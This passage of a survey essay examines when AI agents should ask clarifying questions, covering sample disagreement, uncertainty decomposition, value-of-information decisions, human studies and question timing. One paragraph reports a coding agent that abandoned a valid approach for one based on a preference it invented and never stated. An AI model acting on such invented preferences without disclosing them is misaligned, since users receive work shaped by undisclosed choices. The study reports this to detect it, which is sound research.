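If all ten reports use the calendar quarter, the entropy is zero, but all ten may be wrong. The reports can agree by chance. A model that picks the fiscal quarter one time in ten will produce ten calendar reports in a row about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). More samples would make this less likely, but they wouldn't help if the model always takes "last quarter" to mean the calendar quarter. All its samples share the same training and context, so a thousand identical reports would be no better evidence of what the manager meant than one. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) makes this criticism of ClarifyGPT, which asks no question when its samples agree.

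Answers can also disagree because of mistakes, even when the request is clear. Suppose the manager had written "fiscal quarter" and all ten reports used it, but three overlooked a page of the ledger and gave a lower total. Grouping the reports by total would again give 0.88 bits. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) compared five programs per request and found that GPT-4's programs conflicted at a rate of 14.09% on clear requests and 28.29% on ambiguous ones.

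*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces such false alarms by starting from a possible question instead of from the disagreement. The model writes two plausible answers to the question, then three programs for each answer. The system runs all six programs on at least seven shared inputs and counts an output only if at least two of the three programs for that answer agree on it. It keeps the question if the two answers lead to different outputs on at least one input. In the sales example, the agent would write three summaries for the fiscal quarter and three for the calendar quarter, then compare the totals, and an arithmetic error in one summary would not trigger a question.

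The check removes some needed questions along with the unneeded ones. When Fang and colleagues removed it from the system running on GPT-5-mini, the share of the system's questions that were needed fell from 36.2% to 28.0%, but the system asked 38.9% of all needed questions, up from 34.6%. The check also cannot test a question that the model never generated.

### Uncertainty about wishes and uncertainty about means

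An agent may be unsure which result the user wants, how to produce it, or both. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) notes that a task can be ill-posed even when the assistant is able to carry out every interpretation. For example, an agent may be able to add up the figures for either quarter but not know which quarter the manager wants.

Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, separate the two by adding clarifications to the request. The model writes several clarified versions, answers each one, and the method compares the answers. If *Y* is the answer and *C* is the clarification, the total entropy splits into two parts:

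*H*(*Y*) = *I*(*Y*; *C*) + *H*(*Y* | *C*).

*H*(*Y* | *C*) is the average disagreement that remains once the model has a clarification, and the mutual information, *I*(*Y*; *C*), is the disagreement that the clarifications remove. Suppose the ten sales reports split seven to three, which is 0.88 bits of disagreement. If they all agree once the agent is told which quarter to use, all of that disagreement came from the request. If it came from the overlooked ledger page instead, specifying the quarter removes none of it.

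This works only if the model proposes the right clarifications. If it suggests "one page" and "two pages" but never mentions the quarter, the method will wrongly attribute the disagreement about dates to the model's own limits. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) tries to infer the source of uncertainty from the spread of answers alone, without rewriting the request. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) treats the randomness with which a model picks its words as a third source, separate from unclear requests and gaps in knowledge.

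Sampling several responses at every step is slow and expensive for an agent, so Matsnev asked for two scores in a single response. The agent first rates how incomplete the request is, then chooses an action and rates how confident it is that the action will advance the task. A low confidence score alone is hard to interpret because the search may be difficult or the user may not have said what colour of shirt to buy.

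Matsnev tested this on two sets of tasks, half of which were deliberately incomplete. In WebShop-Clarification, an agent shops in a simulated online store, and the incomplete requests lack details such as colour or material. In ALFWorld-Clarification, it does chores in a simulated home, and the incomplete requests lack either the object or the place to put it. If the agent asked about an incomplete task, it received the full request. Five models attempted 100 tasks under each method.

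Both baselines used a single confidence score. One discarded the score after each step, while the other, called Uncertainty-Aware Memory, kept it in the agent's history. The table gives the F1 score averaged over the five models. Precision is the share of incomplete tasks among those on which the agent asked a question, and recall is the share of all incomplete tasks on which it asked. The last row is a calculation rather than an experimental result.

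| Method | Shopping | Household |
|---|---|---|
| One confidence score, discarded after each step | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| One confidence score, kept in history | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Separate rating of the request | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Asking on every task | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The separate rating clearly beat both baselines, but an agent that always asked would have done better on the shopping tasks and about as well on the household tasks. F1 favors such an agent because it doesn't count correct decisions not to ask. Even when all correct decisions are counted, the separate rating was right on an average of only 49% of the shopping tasks, compared with 68% of the household tasks, while always asking would be right on half.

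GPT-OSS-120B did particularly badly in the shop. Judging by its precision and recall, it asked about roughly a quarter of the incomplete requests and four fifths of the complete ones.

Some of the gain may come from fuller instructions rather than from separating the two kinds of uncertainty. Matsnev's prompt defined the scale, told the model to be meticulous about open choices, and required it to ask a question when the score exceeded a fixed threshold. The baseline prompts only told the model to seek clarification if the goal was ambiguous.

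The extra rating may make agents slightly worse at the task. Across these tasks and three standard benchmarks, average success fell from 28.6% with the discarded score to 27.8% with the remembered score and 27.0% with the separate rating. The 1.6-point drop could be partly chance, since each agent attempted each task only once. In runs where the agent failed only after the rating was added, Matsnev saw it discuss at length whether the request was complete, then think little about what to do.

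### Giving the job to a separate agent

If judging whether a request is complete interferes with doing the work, a second agent could do the judging. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) tested this on incomplete versions of the SWE-bench Verified issues. An Intent Agent checks the work history for missing information, while a Main Agent explores and edits the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in OpenHands, the pair solved 69.40% of the issues, compared with 61.20% for a single agent that could also ask questions.

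A practitioner's blog post, *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), gives further results from the study. Claude solved 54.80% of the incomplete issues without asking questions, and 70.40% when given the full specifications. The pair of agents therefore closed about 94% of this gap, compared with 41% for the single agent. Kimi K2.6 also reached 69.40% with two agents, compared with 61.60% with one and 72.80% with full specifications.

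According to the same post, the Claude pair asked about 68.8% of the issues. It solved 76.92% of the rest, almost the same as the agent that could not ask (77.56%). By subtraction, that agent solved only about 44% of the issues the pair asked about, so the Intent Agent was largely picking out issues that the Main Agent could not solve unaided. Some of these may have been hard for other reasons, but the pair solved 65.99% of the issues it asked about, which suggests that missing information was often the problem.

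The pair's advantage could come partly from the extra computation the second agent uses on every issue. A single agent given the same extra computation might also do better.

Fang and colleagues later ran their own comparison on ClarifyCodeBench, a set of programming tasks with a list of questions that an agent should ask. They used 419 incomplete tasks and 80 complete ones and allowed up to five questions per task. The table gives averages over four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

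| Method | Questions that were needed (precision) | Needed questions asked (recall) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coding model decides | 41.6% | 19.3% | 25.3% |
| Separate agent (Ask-or-Assume) | 33.0% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Sample disagreement (ClarifyGPT) | 16.6% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
| Checked questions (CONTRA) | 45.4% | 38.0% | 41.2% |

On ClarifyCodeBench, the separate agent found only a few more of the needed questions and asked more unnecessary ones. This is much less impressive than the SWE-bench result, but Edwards and Schuster counted solved issues there, while ClarifyCodeBench counts matches with a prepared list of questions. A useful question that isn't on the list therefore counts as unnecessary. Better detection also barely improved the final code. With GPT-5.5, 62.5% of incomplete tasks were solved when the coding model made the decision itself, and 64.6% with CONTRA.

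A separate reviewer notices different things from the agent doing the work. Fang and colleagues had Claude Code complete 40 small programming tasks, then compared the choices it reported with those found by a reviewer that saw the request and the changed code but not the report. Of 262 choices, the reviewer alone found 116, the agent alone reported 89, and 57 appeared in both lists. This is good evidence that neither list was complete, though it doesn't show how many of the choices a user would care about.

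The separate detector can be a classifier instead of an agent. *Curiosity by Design* (2025) trains one to flag incomplete programming requests before another model writes any code.

### Should an uncertain agent ask?

"A model that is uncertain should ask" sounds obvious, but it depends on several premises:

1. The agent is uncertain because it lacks some piece of information.
2. The user has that information and can state it.
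3. The answer would lead the agent to do something better.
4. The improvement is worth the interruption.

Suppose a user reports that a program crashes when somebody opens an empty file, and asks for the message "This file is empty" instead. The desired behaviour is clear, but the agent doesn't know whether the fault lies in the code that reads the file or the code that displays it, so its confidence is low and its sampled repairs differ. The user probably doesn't know either, so the agent should read the code and run the program rather than ask which function to change.

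The case changes if the user wrote the program. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that some agents solved more issues when the user had told them which files to change, so a user can sometimes help with how to do the work as well as what the result should be. The case also changes if the possible repairs behave differently, for example if one also rejects files that contain only blank lines, because the choice then depends on what the user wants. A good way to check for such differences is to run both repairs on the same files, as CONTRA does with its candidate programs.

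An agent can also be confident in a false assumption. In *ClarEval* (2026), a request to "organize" a list of records left the intended order unclear. GPT-5 Coder asked whether this meant sorting and, if so, in which order. CodeLlama-70B sorted the records by ID in ascending order without expressing any doubt. A rule of asking only when uncertain would give CodeLlama no reason to ask, although it is the agent that most needs to. A low score for request uncertainty or ten identical samples would not reveal its mistake either.

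An agent can also consider the right option and still not ask. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent running DeepSeek V4 Flash that had to add a feature to cattrs, a Python library that turns dictionaries into typed objects. Before writing any code, the agent considered applying new data only to the fields that had failed, which met the requirement. It then chose another approach to keep a certain error, a preference not stated in the task. The final program would show no sign of doubt, but a detector that read the agent's reasoning might have caught the abandoned option and the invented preference.

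### What files, history and memory can settle

Old board papers may show how long the summary should be, and a project's existing code may show how its developers name functions or handle errors. Earlier messages may contain an answer that the user should not have to repeat.

The agent needs a standard for deciding when a record answers a question. Fang and colleagues require that the text support one answer and rule out the other, and that the model cite the passage. They apply this strict standard only to the written requirement, but it would also suit old emails and documents. When they removed this step with GPT-5-mini, the share of questions that were needed fell from 36.2% to 26.5%, a larger drop than when they removed the check on program behaviour. Many unnecessary questions evidently had answers in the request itself.

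Agents still miss much of what they could infer. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) measured how much of the necessary unstated information coding agents recovered before writing code. Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode recovered the intent and scope of a request better than details of the code, such as how its parts fit together and what its data mean. Averaged over six models, Claude Code recovered 54.2% of the information about code structure and Codex 42.0%. A blog post on the benchmark, *SWE-RPG* (2026), reports that failure to recover implicit requirements accounted for 24.5% to 46.0% of the agents' failures. Asking the user more questions would be a poor remedy where the answer is already in the code.

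An agent's memory of a user can supply personal preferences that a request leaves out, such as a preference for short functions or one-page summaries. *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* tests this by giving 12 models ambiguous programming requests with and without the user's history, and measures how often they succeed at the first attempt and how many turns they need. It also proposes a way to control the use of that history, which seems necessary because an old preference may not apply to a new task. For example, the manager's last eight summaries may have been cheerful because the last eight quarters were good, and that tone may not suit a bad quarter.

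Records are least likely to help with things everybody takes for granted. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* points out that people often leave out what seems obvious to them. If everyone at the firm knows that "quarter" means the fiscal quarter, they may never have written it down. Some records show only the options. The agents tested by Ji and colleagues could list a project's code branches, but the list didn't show which one the user wanted to delete.

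An agent sometimes discovers, while looking things up, that it needs information it can't look up. Fang and colleagues describe a request to add support for Brotli, a compression format, to the Python library Requests. The feature needs version 1.25 or later of another library, urllib3, but Requests accepts versions as old as 1.21.1. An agent can find both version numbers in the files, but the files don't show whether the developer would rather stop supporting the old versions, warn people who use them, or let the feature silently do nothing.

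## Whether to ask, and when

The agent can't tell from the files which option the developer who wants Brotli support would choose, so it has to ask or guess. A guess may save time if the developer could reverse a wrong choice in a minute, but asking is worth the short delay if the wrong choice would reach thousands of users in the next release.

### When a question pays for itself

Let *p* be the probability that the agent's best guess is right, *L* the loss to the user if it is wrong, and *c* the cost of a question. Minutes of the user's time can serve as the unit for both costs. An agent that acts on its guess causes an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L*. An agent that asks costs the user *c* but then gets the task right, as long as the answer settles the matter. A question therefore pays when

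(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*.

Suppose the agent is 80% sure that the sales manager means the fiscal quarter. A summary of the wrong quarter would waste 30 minutes of the manager's time, and a question takes two minutes to read and answer. The expected loss from guessing is 0.2 × 30 = 6 minutes, so the agent should ask. If the agent is 95% sure, the expected loss is 1.5 minutes, so it should go ahead without asking.

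The same inequality implies that the agent should act when its confidence is above 1 − *c*/*L*. For a two-minute question, this threshold depends on the loss as follows.

| Loss from a wrong guess | Act if confidence exceeds |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 93.3% |
| 2 hours | 98.3% |
| 10 hours | 99.7% |

A fixed instruction such as "ask if you are less than 90% sure" is right only when a wrong guess would lose 20 minutes. An agent following it would ask needless questions about a draft that takes ten minutes to redo, and too few about an email that would take days to put right. The coding agents that Ji and colleagues tested acted about as often on shared systems as on contained ones, so they were far from adjusting their caution to the possible loss.

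An answer doesn't always help. The manager may not know it, may misread the question, or may give an answer that the agent then ignores. Let *q* be the chance that the answer turns a wrong guess into a right one. The agent should then ask when

*q*(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*.

If the agent is 80% confident and a wrong guess would waste 30 minutes, a two-minute question is worth asking only if *q* is above one third. A bare question about tone would probably fail this test, because the manager can't answer it yet. So would asking someone who reported a crash to say which function contains the fault.

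The comparison also depends on what else the agent could do without asking. It could print the figures for both quarters and let the manager delete one column. If that takes the manager one minute, it is quicker than both the question (two minutes) and the guess (six). The value of information accounts for this option, because it is the time an answer would save compared with the best action available without it. Here even a perfect answer could save at most one minute, which is less than the question takes, so the agent should not ask. The agent could also show a plan or draft, though checking one usually takes the user longer than answering a short question.

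### From an email assistant to language models

Eric Horvitz brought this reasoning to everyday software in his 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. ("Mixed-initiative" means that either the user or the program can take the next step.) He thought that the automated assistants of the time guessed badly at what users wanted, took too little account of the benefits and drawbacks of acting, and intervened at bad times. His email assistant, LookOut, had to decide when to help schedule a meeting and when to start a dialogue with the user first. Mutlu's lecture notes on the paper quote its central claim, that "ideal action under uncertainty hinges on a consideration of expected utility".

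A program can also use the value of information to choose which question to ask. *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (online since 2013) describes an automated receptionist that does this. For each fact it could learn, it works out the best decision under each possible value and weights the results by how likely that value is. An exact calculation would have to cover every possible sequence of questions and answers, which quickly becomes unmanageable.

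Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, trained a neural network to make a similar estimate for questions about online posts. The value of a question is

Σ P(answer | post, question) × U(post + answer),

summed over the possible answers. P is the probability of getting that answer, and U measures how much more complete the post would be with the answer added. A question scores badly if the useful answers are unlikely or the likely answers add little. The formula doesn't include the cost of asking, and its measure of usefulness is the completeness of the post, not the harm from a mistake. It can rank questions, but it can't show whether even the best one is worth an interruption.

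In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that weighs the burden of asking the user a question against the harm of acting on a wrong guess. The agent lists what the user might want, and a language model assigns each possibility a probability. For each candidate question, the model predicts how a user who wanted each thing would reply, and revises the probabilities for every possible reply. The agent then estimates how much the reply would improve its best action. It asks the question with the largest net gain, or acts if no question is worth the burden. To keep the calculation manageable, the agent looks only one question ahead and uses questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.

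Dong and colleagues tested this rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks: guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, recommending a flight and shopping online. A correct diagnosis scored ten times as much as a correct animal guess, while the penalty per question was the same. The rule calls for more questions when more is at stake, and the agent using it kept asking about a patient for several rounds after an agent with a fixed confidence threshold had stopped.

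The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers tuned only the alternatives, separately for each condition. It did worse when the penalty for asking questions was high. The table gives the average reward, after subtracting this penalty, for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the animal and disease tasks combined.

| Cost per question | Best tuned alternative | Value of information |
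|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0.00 (never asking) | −0.96 |

When the penalty for asking was highest, the agent would have done better not to ask any questions. An agent with accurate estimates should never do worse on average than one that doesn't ask, because it asks only when it expects a net gain. The negative reward therefore suggests that the agent overestimated how much the answers would help, though chance may also have contributed.

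Suri and colleagues apply the idea to tool calls. According to *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026), their method calculates the value of perfect information about a tool's parameters and separates uncertainty about what the user specified from uncertainty in the model's predictions. An agent booking a flight, for instance, could compare the value of learning the date with the value of learning the preferred seat.

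### The numbers an agent doesn't have

Besides the chance that the answer helps, the formula requires three numbers that an agent can't observe directly. A model's confidence is well calibrated if its guesses are right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Dong and colleagues found the models reasonably well calibrated on animals but less so on diseases. Similarly, Matsnev's ratings meant different things in different models.

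Suppose the true probability in the sales example is 80%, but the model reports 95%. It will guess, and the manager will lose six minutes on average instead of two. If the true probability is instead 95% and the model reports 80%, it will ask a two-minute question to avoid an expected loss of 1.5 minutes, wasting half a minute. Overconfidence wastes more time here, and the waste grows with *L*. But the estimate doesn't have to be precise. With these numbers, asking is right for any probability below 93%, so the agent will correctly ask whether it estimates a true 80% as 70% or 90%.

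How much a wrong guess or a question inconveniences the user depends on the user's situation. If the summary covers the wrong quarter, the manager loses half an hour if they read it carefully before forwarding it, but if they forward it unread, the board may discuss the wrong figures. A question that takes two minutes to answer at a quiet desk can be far more disruptive during a negotiation. The agent may have no way to tell which situation the user is in.

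One solution is to let the user set the penalty for asking. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, do this with a word budget in one of their experiments. Messages within the budget carry no penalty, and longer ones are penalized in proportion to the excess. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question, no matter how many came before. They describe this as a simplification and note that their method would accept a more realistic penalty.

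Neither approach solves the problem of how to weigh the number of words a user reads against the quality of the answer. A word budget makes sense only if somebody has decided how much reading a better answer is worth. Most users have never thought about that, and their view may change from one task to the next.

### When the user can correct the result

A wrong guess wastes less time if the user can easily correct it. Suppose the manager can spot the wrong quarter and have it fixed in three minutes. If the agent is 80% confident, the expected loss from guessing falls to 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 minutes, so asking a two-minute question no longer saves time.

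This holds only if the manager spots the mistake. If the manager spots it half the time, a wrong guess wastes 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 30 = 16.5 minutes on average, the expected loss from guessing is 3.3 minutes, and the agent should ask. With these figures, guessing is better only if the manager would catch at least about 75% of wrong guesses. Printing the dates at the top of the page may help the manager catch enough of them, which is the practical reason to state an assumption.

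REVOIR, a method by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, takes such corrections into account. It keeps a small set of weighted hypotheses about what the user wants and simulates two futures. In one, the agent asks, gets an answer and then acts. In the other, the agent acts at once and the user either accepts the result or corrects it. REVOIR chooses the option with the higher value after subtracting a penalty for the messages.

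One test of REVOIR used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions, and a simulated user. In one version the agent's first answer was final, and in the other the user could correct it. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, REVOIR asked fewer questions when corrections were possible, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell. All the other methods produced more of both, even though the user's corrections had made some of the questions unnecessary.

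In a second test, REVOIR prepared meals in a simulated kitchen for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. It met 58.8% of preferences for users from a set it had seen and 56.0% for new users. A model that other researchers had trained for the task met 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also scored about six points higher than an agent that always asked, but only when it had examples of other users' preferences. Without those examples, the two scored about the same, though REVOIR asked about one eleventh as many questions. The researchers set the penalty for asking a question close to zero, so the test doesn't show how well the method works when interruptions carry a high penalty.

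Longer reasoning did not lead to better decisions about whether to ask. Without an explicit method for weighing clarifying questions, GPT-5.4 mini asked very few at reasoning-effort settings above "low", and its answers improved little and unevenly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues think the model spent the extra effort on composing its answer rather than on checking whether it had understood the question.

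### How people decide

People face the same choice when somebody asks them for something. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people weigh uncertainty against cost as the formula suggests.

In the first experiment, 125 people read scenes such as a customer walking into a bar and asking what drinks there are. The menu had two categories, such as cocktails and soft drinks, with either two or four drinks in each. The customer was either equally likely to want each category or almost certain to want one of them. Participants could list everything, list one category, or ask what the customer was looking for.

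With the long menu, people asked more often when they were unsure which category the customer wanted. With the short menu, uncertainty made no clear difference to how often they asked, and people who were unsure tended to list everything. Listing four drinks is an easy way to avoid a question, as is printing the figures for both quarters.

The researchers explain this with expected regret, the average shortfall between the best action available now and the action the person would choose if they knew the goal. It is another name for the expected value of perfect information. In their model, a short answer is worth 1 if it covers the right category and 0 if it doesn't. A full list is worth 1 − δ, where δ is the effort of giving it. The probability of asking rises with expected regret *R*:

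P(ask) = 1 / (1 + e^(−τ(*R* − *c*))).

The constant *c* can represent the cost of asking, and τ sets how sharply the probability rises around *c*. The researchers estimated from the participants' choices that δ was 0.32 for the long menu and 0.11 for the short one, with τ = 3.6 and *c* = 0.18. They also estimated that participants gave the less likely category a probability of 0.49 when unsure and 0.17 when they had a good idea of the preference. With these average estimates, the formula gives the following approximate predictions.

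| Menu and preference | Best action without asking | Expected regret | Predicted share who ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, preference unclear | List everything | 0.32 | 62% |
| Long, preference fairly clear | List the likely category | 0.17 | 49% |
| Short, preference unclear | List everything | 0.11 | 44% |
| Short, preference fairly clear | List everything | 0.11 | 44% |

The two rows for the short menu are identical because a full list covers both categories, so its value doesn't depend on what the customer wants.

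The model fitted the share of people who asked, but only part of the pattern in the other answers. When both categories were equally likely, participants favoured whichever one was mentioned last in the scene, which the model can't explain. Removing either the effort of listing or the uncertainty from the model made the fit significantly worse, so both seem to matter. The researchers did not vary how burdensome it was to ask.

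In the second experiment, 120 people rated how likely they were to take various actions after an instruction. For example, a friend might ask for a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. Other scenes carried the risk of a serious mistake, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

On a scale from 0 to 100, the rating for a clarifying question rose by about 20 points with a second possibility, but a third made no measurable difference. This fits a threshold, since a third possibility can't change the decision if a question is already worthwhile with two. Willingness to act immediately fell by about 26 points with the second possibility and another 8 with the third.

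Higher stakes raised the rating for a question by a surprisingly small 4.5 points (95% credible interval 0.4 to 8.5). Under the formula, the change between a cabinet and a door should be much larger, unless people already thought the question about the cabinet was worth asking. The participants were also only imagining the damage. The researchers fitted their model to the first experiment alone, partly because they had no common unit for the effort of a long answer and the harm from a broken door. An agent that has to put a number on *L* faces the same difficulty.

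### What OpenAI tells its models

Developers can also give a model a rule in ordinary language and let it judge when to ask. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* listed "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among the default behaviours in the Model Spec, the company's description of how its models should behave. The rule doesn't specify when a question is necessary.

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) is more specific about the risk that an assistant pursues the wrong goal. Its example is an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and ask "as appropriate". *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that OpenAI expects models to fill in details themselves in agentic settings, while carefully controlling real-world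 side effects.

These instructions don't use the formula's quantities, but they are consistent with it. An assumption matters only if a different one would change what the agent does, which is also when an answer can have value. Controlling side effects reduces *L*. For example, an agent that moves old files into a new folder has much less reason to ask than one about to delete them, because the user can move them back.

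A model can follow a written rule without a calibrated estimate of *p*, but "as appropriate" leaves the difficult cases undecided. If an agent is fairly sure which files are junk and the user is busy, two careful readers of the rule could disagree about whether the agent should ask. That also makes it hard to test whether a model follows the rule.

### Answers lose value as the work goes on

So far, the agent has had only one chance to decide whether to ask. In a long task, it can also wait. As it reads files, it may find evidence that makes a question unnecessary, but it also does more work that may turn out to be wrong.

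*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) sets an upper limit on the value of an answer that arrives after the agent has started work. If a share *C* of the actions so far depended on the missing detail, the answer is worth at most 1 − *C* times what it was worth at the start. For example, a question that could have saved six minutes if asked before the agent began can save at most 1.8 minutes once *C* reaches 70%, so it is no longer worth asking if that takes two minutes.

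To measure the loss, the researchers took 84 incomplete tasks from Pu and colleagues' set. They recorded how many actions each model needed with the full request, then ran the incomplete version and inserted the missing information as a user message after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number. The agents could not ask for the information, so the results don't depend on whether they noticed that something was missing.

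The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas consists of short tasks that use real software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real code. "Goal" refers to what the user wants produced, "input" refers to the data to use, and "constraint" refers to the rules to follow. Each row covers 18 to 31 task-model pairs.

| Missing information | Never given | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Full request |
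|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

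The clearest result is on MCP-Atlas, where clarifying the goal helped less the later it came. In one task, the user wanted data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet, and the models produced JSON, a format for programs, unless they were told that the user meant CSV. Telling them early solved the problem. When they were told halfway through, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions. By the 90% point, all three had already finished in the wrong format. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so "10%" means after the first action or, in the longest tasks, the second.

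Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about the goal loses nearly all its value after the first 10% of the task, while information about inputs keeps its value until about the halfway point. The table supports this only weakly. On SWE-Bench Pro, learning the goal 90% of the way through still raised success from 0.46 to 0.71. On MCP-Atlas, learning the input halfway through raised it from 0.33 to 0.36, which is about one pair out of 28. They plausibly explain the difference by saying that an agent can often find the right database table by exploring but can't discover the user's preferred format that way. Their data don't yet show how large the difference is.

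Early answers usually seem to help more than late ones, but there seems to be no general cutoff after which an answer is worse than none. The paper's abstract places that cutoff at the midpoint, yet on SWE-Bench Pro, every late answer about a goal, input or constraint led to better results than no answer. The only clear drop in the paper's table is for inputs on MCP-Atlas at the 90% point, where success fell from 0.33 to 0.25.

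Two other parts of the experiment show little about timing. Success on constraint tasks in MCP-Atlas was 0.12 whether or not the request included the rule, so a delay had no benefit to reduce. The tasks in TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace, were so hard that agents with full information about the goal succeeded only 20% of the time. But late answers there led to more wasted work. The share of earlier actions that an agent with the full request would not have taken rose from 0% when the answer came 10% of the way through the task to 21.7% when it came 90% of the way through. This is an upper limit on the waste, because some of those actions gave the agent useful information.

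The researchers also ran 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany in which the agents could ask a simulated user questions. They call these sessions unscripted, but they warned the agents that critical information might be missing and told them to ask for it. The results therefore show when agents asked after being encouraged to do so.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of the first question |
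|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – |

Gemini 3 Flash never asked, despite instructions to do so. The other two usually waited until they had done a third or half of the work, which is late for a question about the goal, judging by the other benchmarks. On TheAgentCompany itself, the timing of answers about goals made no reliable difference. Gulati and colleagues describe GPT-5.2 as asking too much, which is hard to reconcile with every task lacking something. Its questions were often good. For example, it asked whether to use the first quarter of the fiscal or calendar year, which an agent could have asked before opening any files.

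### Asking while there is other work to do

Wang, Liu and Wang show that having plenty of other work can give an agent more reason to ask early, even though it could keep busy while it looks for the answer. Their example is an agent that has to choose a supplier but doesn't know the longest delivery time its manager will accept. The figure may be in the records of earlier orders. The agent can search the records, ask the manager, or do work that doesn't depend on the answer, such as calculating each supplier's total cost.

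The model divides time into equal periods. In each period, the agent can either search or do one unit of other work. The manager is available in only some periods. The agent can leave a question pending while it works or searches, and can withdraw it if a search succeeds.

Suppose a period of delay, sending a question, and the manager's answer each cost 1, and a search costs 0.1. The manager is available half the time. The records contain the answer with probability 0.5, and a single search will find it if it is there. The model then gives these expected total costs.

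| Work left that doesn't need the answer | Search first, then ask | Ask at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with nothing else to do should search first, because it would otherwise spend the period waiting. If it finds the answer, it doesn't have to ask the manager. An agent with a period of work left should ask at once. If the manager is available, the answer arrives while the agent does work it had to do anyway, which a search would have delayed. If the manager isn't available, the agent searches in the meantime. When this agent asks at once instead of searching first, the chance that the manager has to answer rises from 50% to 75%, but the total burden of questions and delay falls.

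The difference of 0.05 is small, and in this example it appears only if the chance that the records contain the answer is between 42% and 52.5%. Below that range the agent should ask at once in both cases, and above it the agent should search first in both. But Wang and colleagues found the same tendency when agents could search repeatedly. In at least 88% of the settings they examined, an extra unit of work raised the number of answers the best policy required from the manager. A good agent may ask more questions because the answers can arrive while it works, so counting questions is a poor way to judge agents.

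When the agent should ask also depends on whether it can withdraw the question. If it can't, the agent with one period of work left should search first, at a cost of 3.60. An interface that makes the agent stop searching once it asks can therefore discourage an early question that would otherwise be worthwhile.

Deciding whether and when to ask is more complicated when several agents depend on the same manager. Suppose task A is urgent and its answer is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't there. With only these two tasks, the manager should answer A first. Now suppose there is also a task C, which is the least urgent and which only the manager can settle. The manager should then answer B first while A's agent searches the records, because that search will probably succeed and leave the manager free for C. No priority score calculated for each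 task separately can get both cases right.

Wang and colleagues propose a policy that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was 0.07% above the lowest possible, and 18% to 31% below that of three simple rules, such as always asking, or searching once before asking. With moderately wrong estimates of the manager's availability or of the chance that a search would succeed, its average cost was at most 0.74% above the lowest possible, though the worst single case was about 10% above.

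They also ran the policy with language-model agents on invented purchasing tasks, with a scripted manager who always gave the right answer. When the manager was rarely available and searching was expensive, the policy cost 11.2% less on average than one in which each agent considered only its own task. When the manager was always available and searching was expensive, the two policies cost the same. The average saving is uncertain because each setting had only ten sets of tasks, but it was close to the 9.4% the model predicted.

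The agents in this model can only ask or search, and a task can't end until one of the two has produced the right answer. A real agent could instead start on the more likely reading of the request and redo the work if the manager corrects it, which would often make an early question less urgent. The manager in the model also answers at most one question per period, whereas people tend to check in, answer several questions and leave again. Wang and colleagues point out that agents would then benefit from having their questions ready when the person arrives.

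## What makes a question useful, and how models learn to ask

Having questions ready when the manager arrives helps the agent writing the sales summary only if the questions are useful. A question is useful if the answer would change the work, the user can give that answer, and the agent then uses it.

- "Do you want prose or slides?" The board accepts either, so the answer changes nothing that matters.
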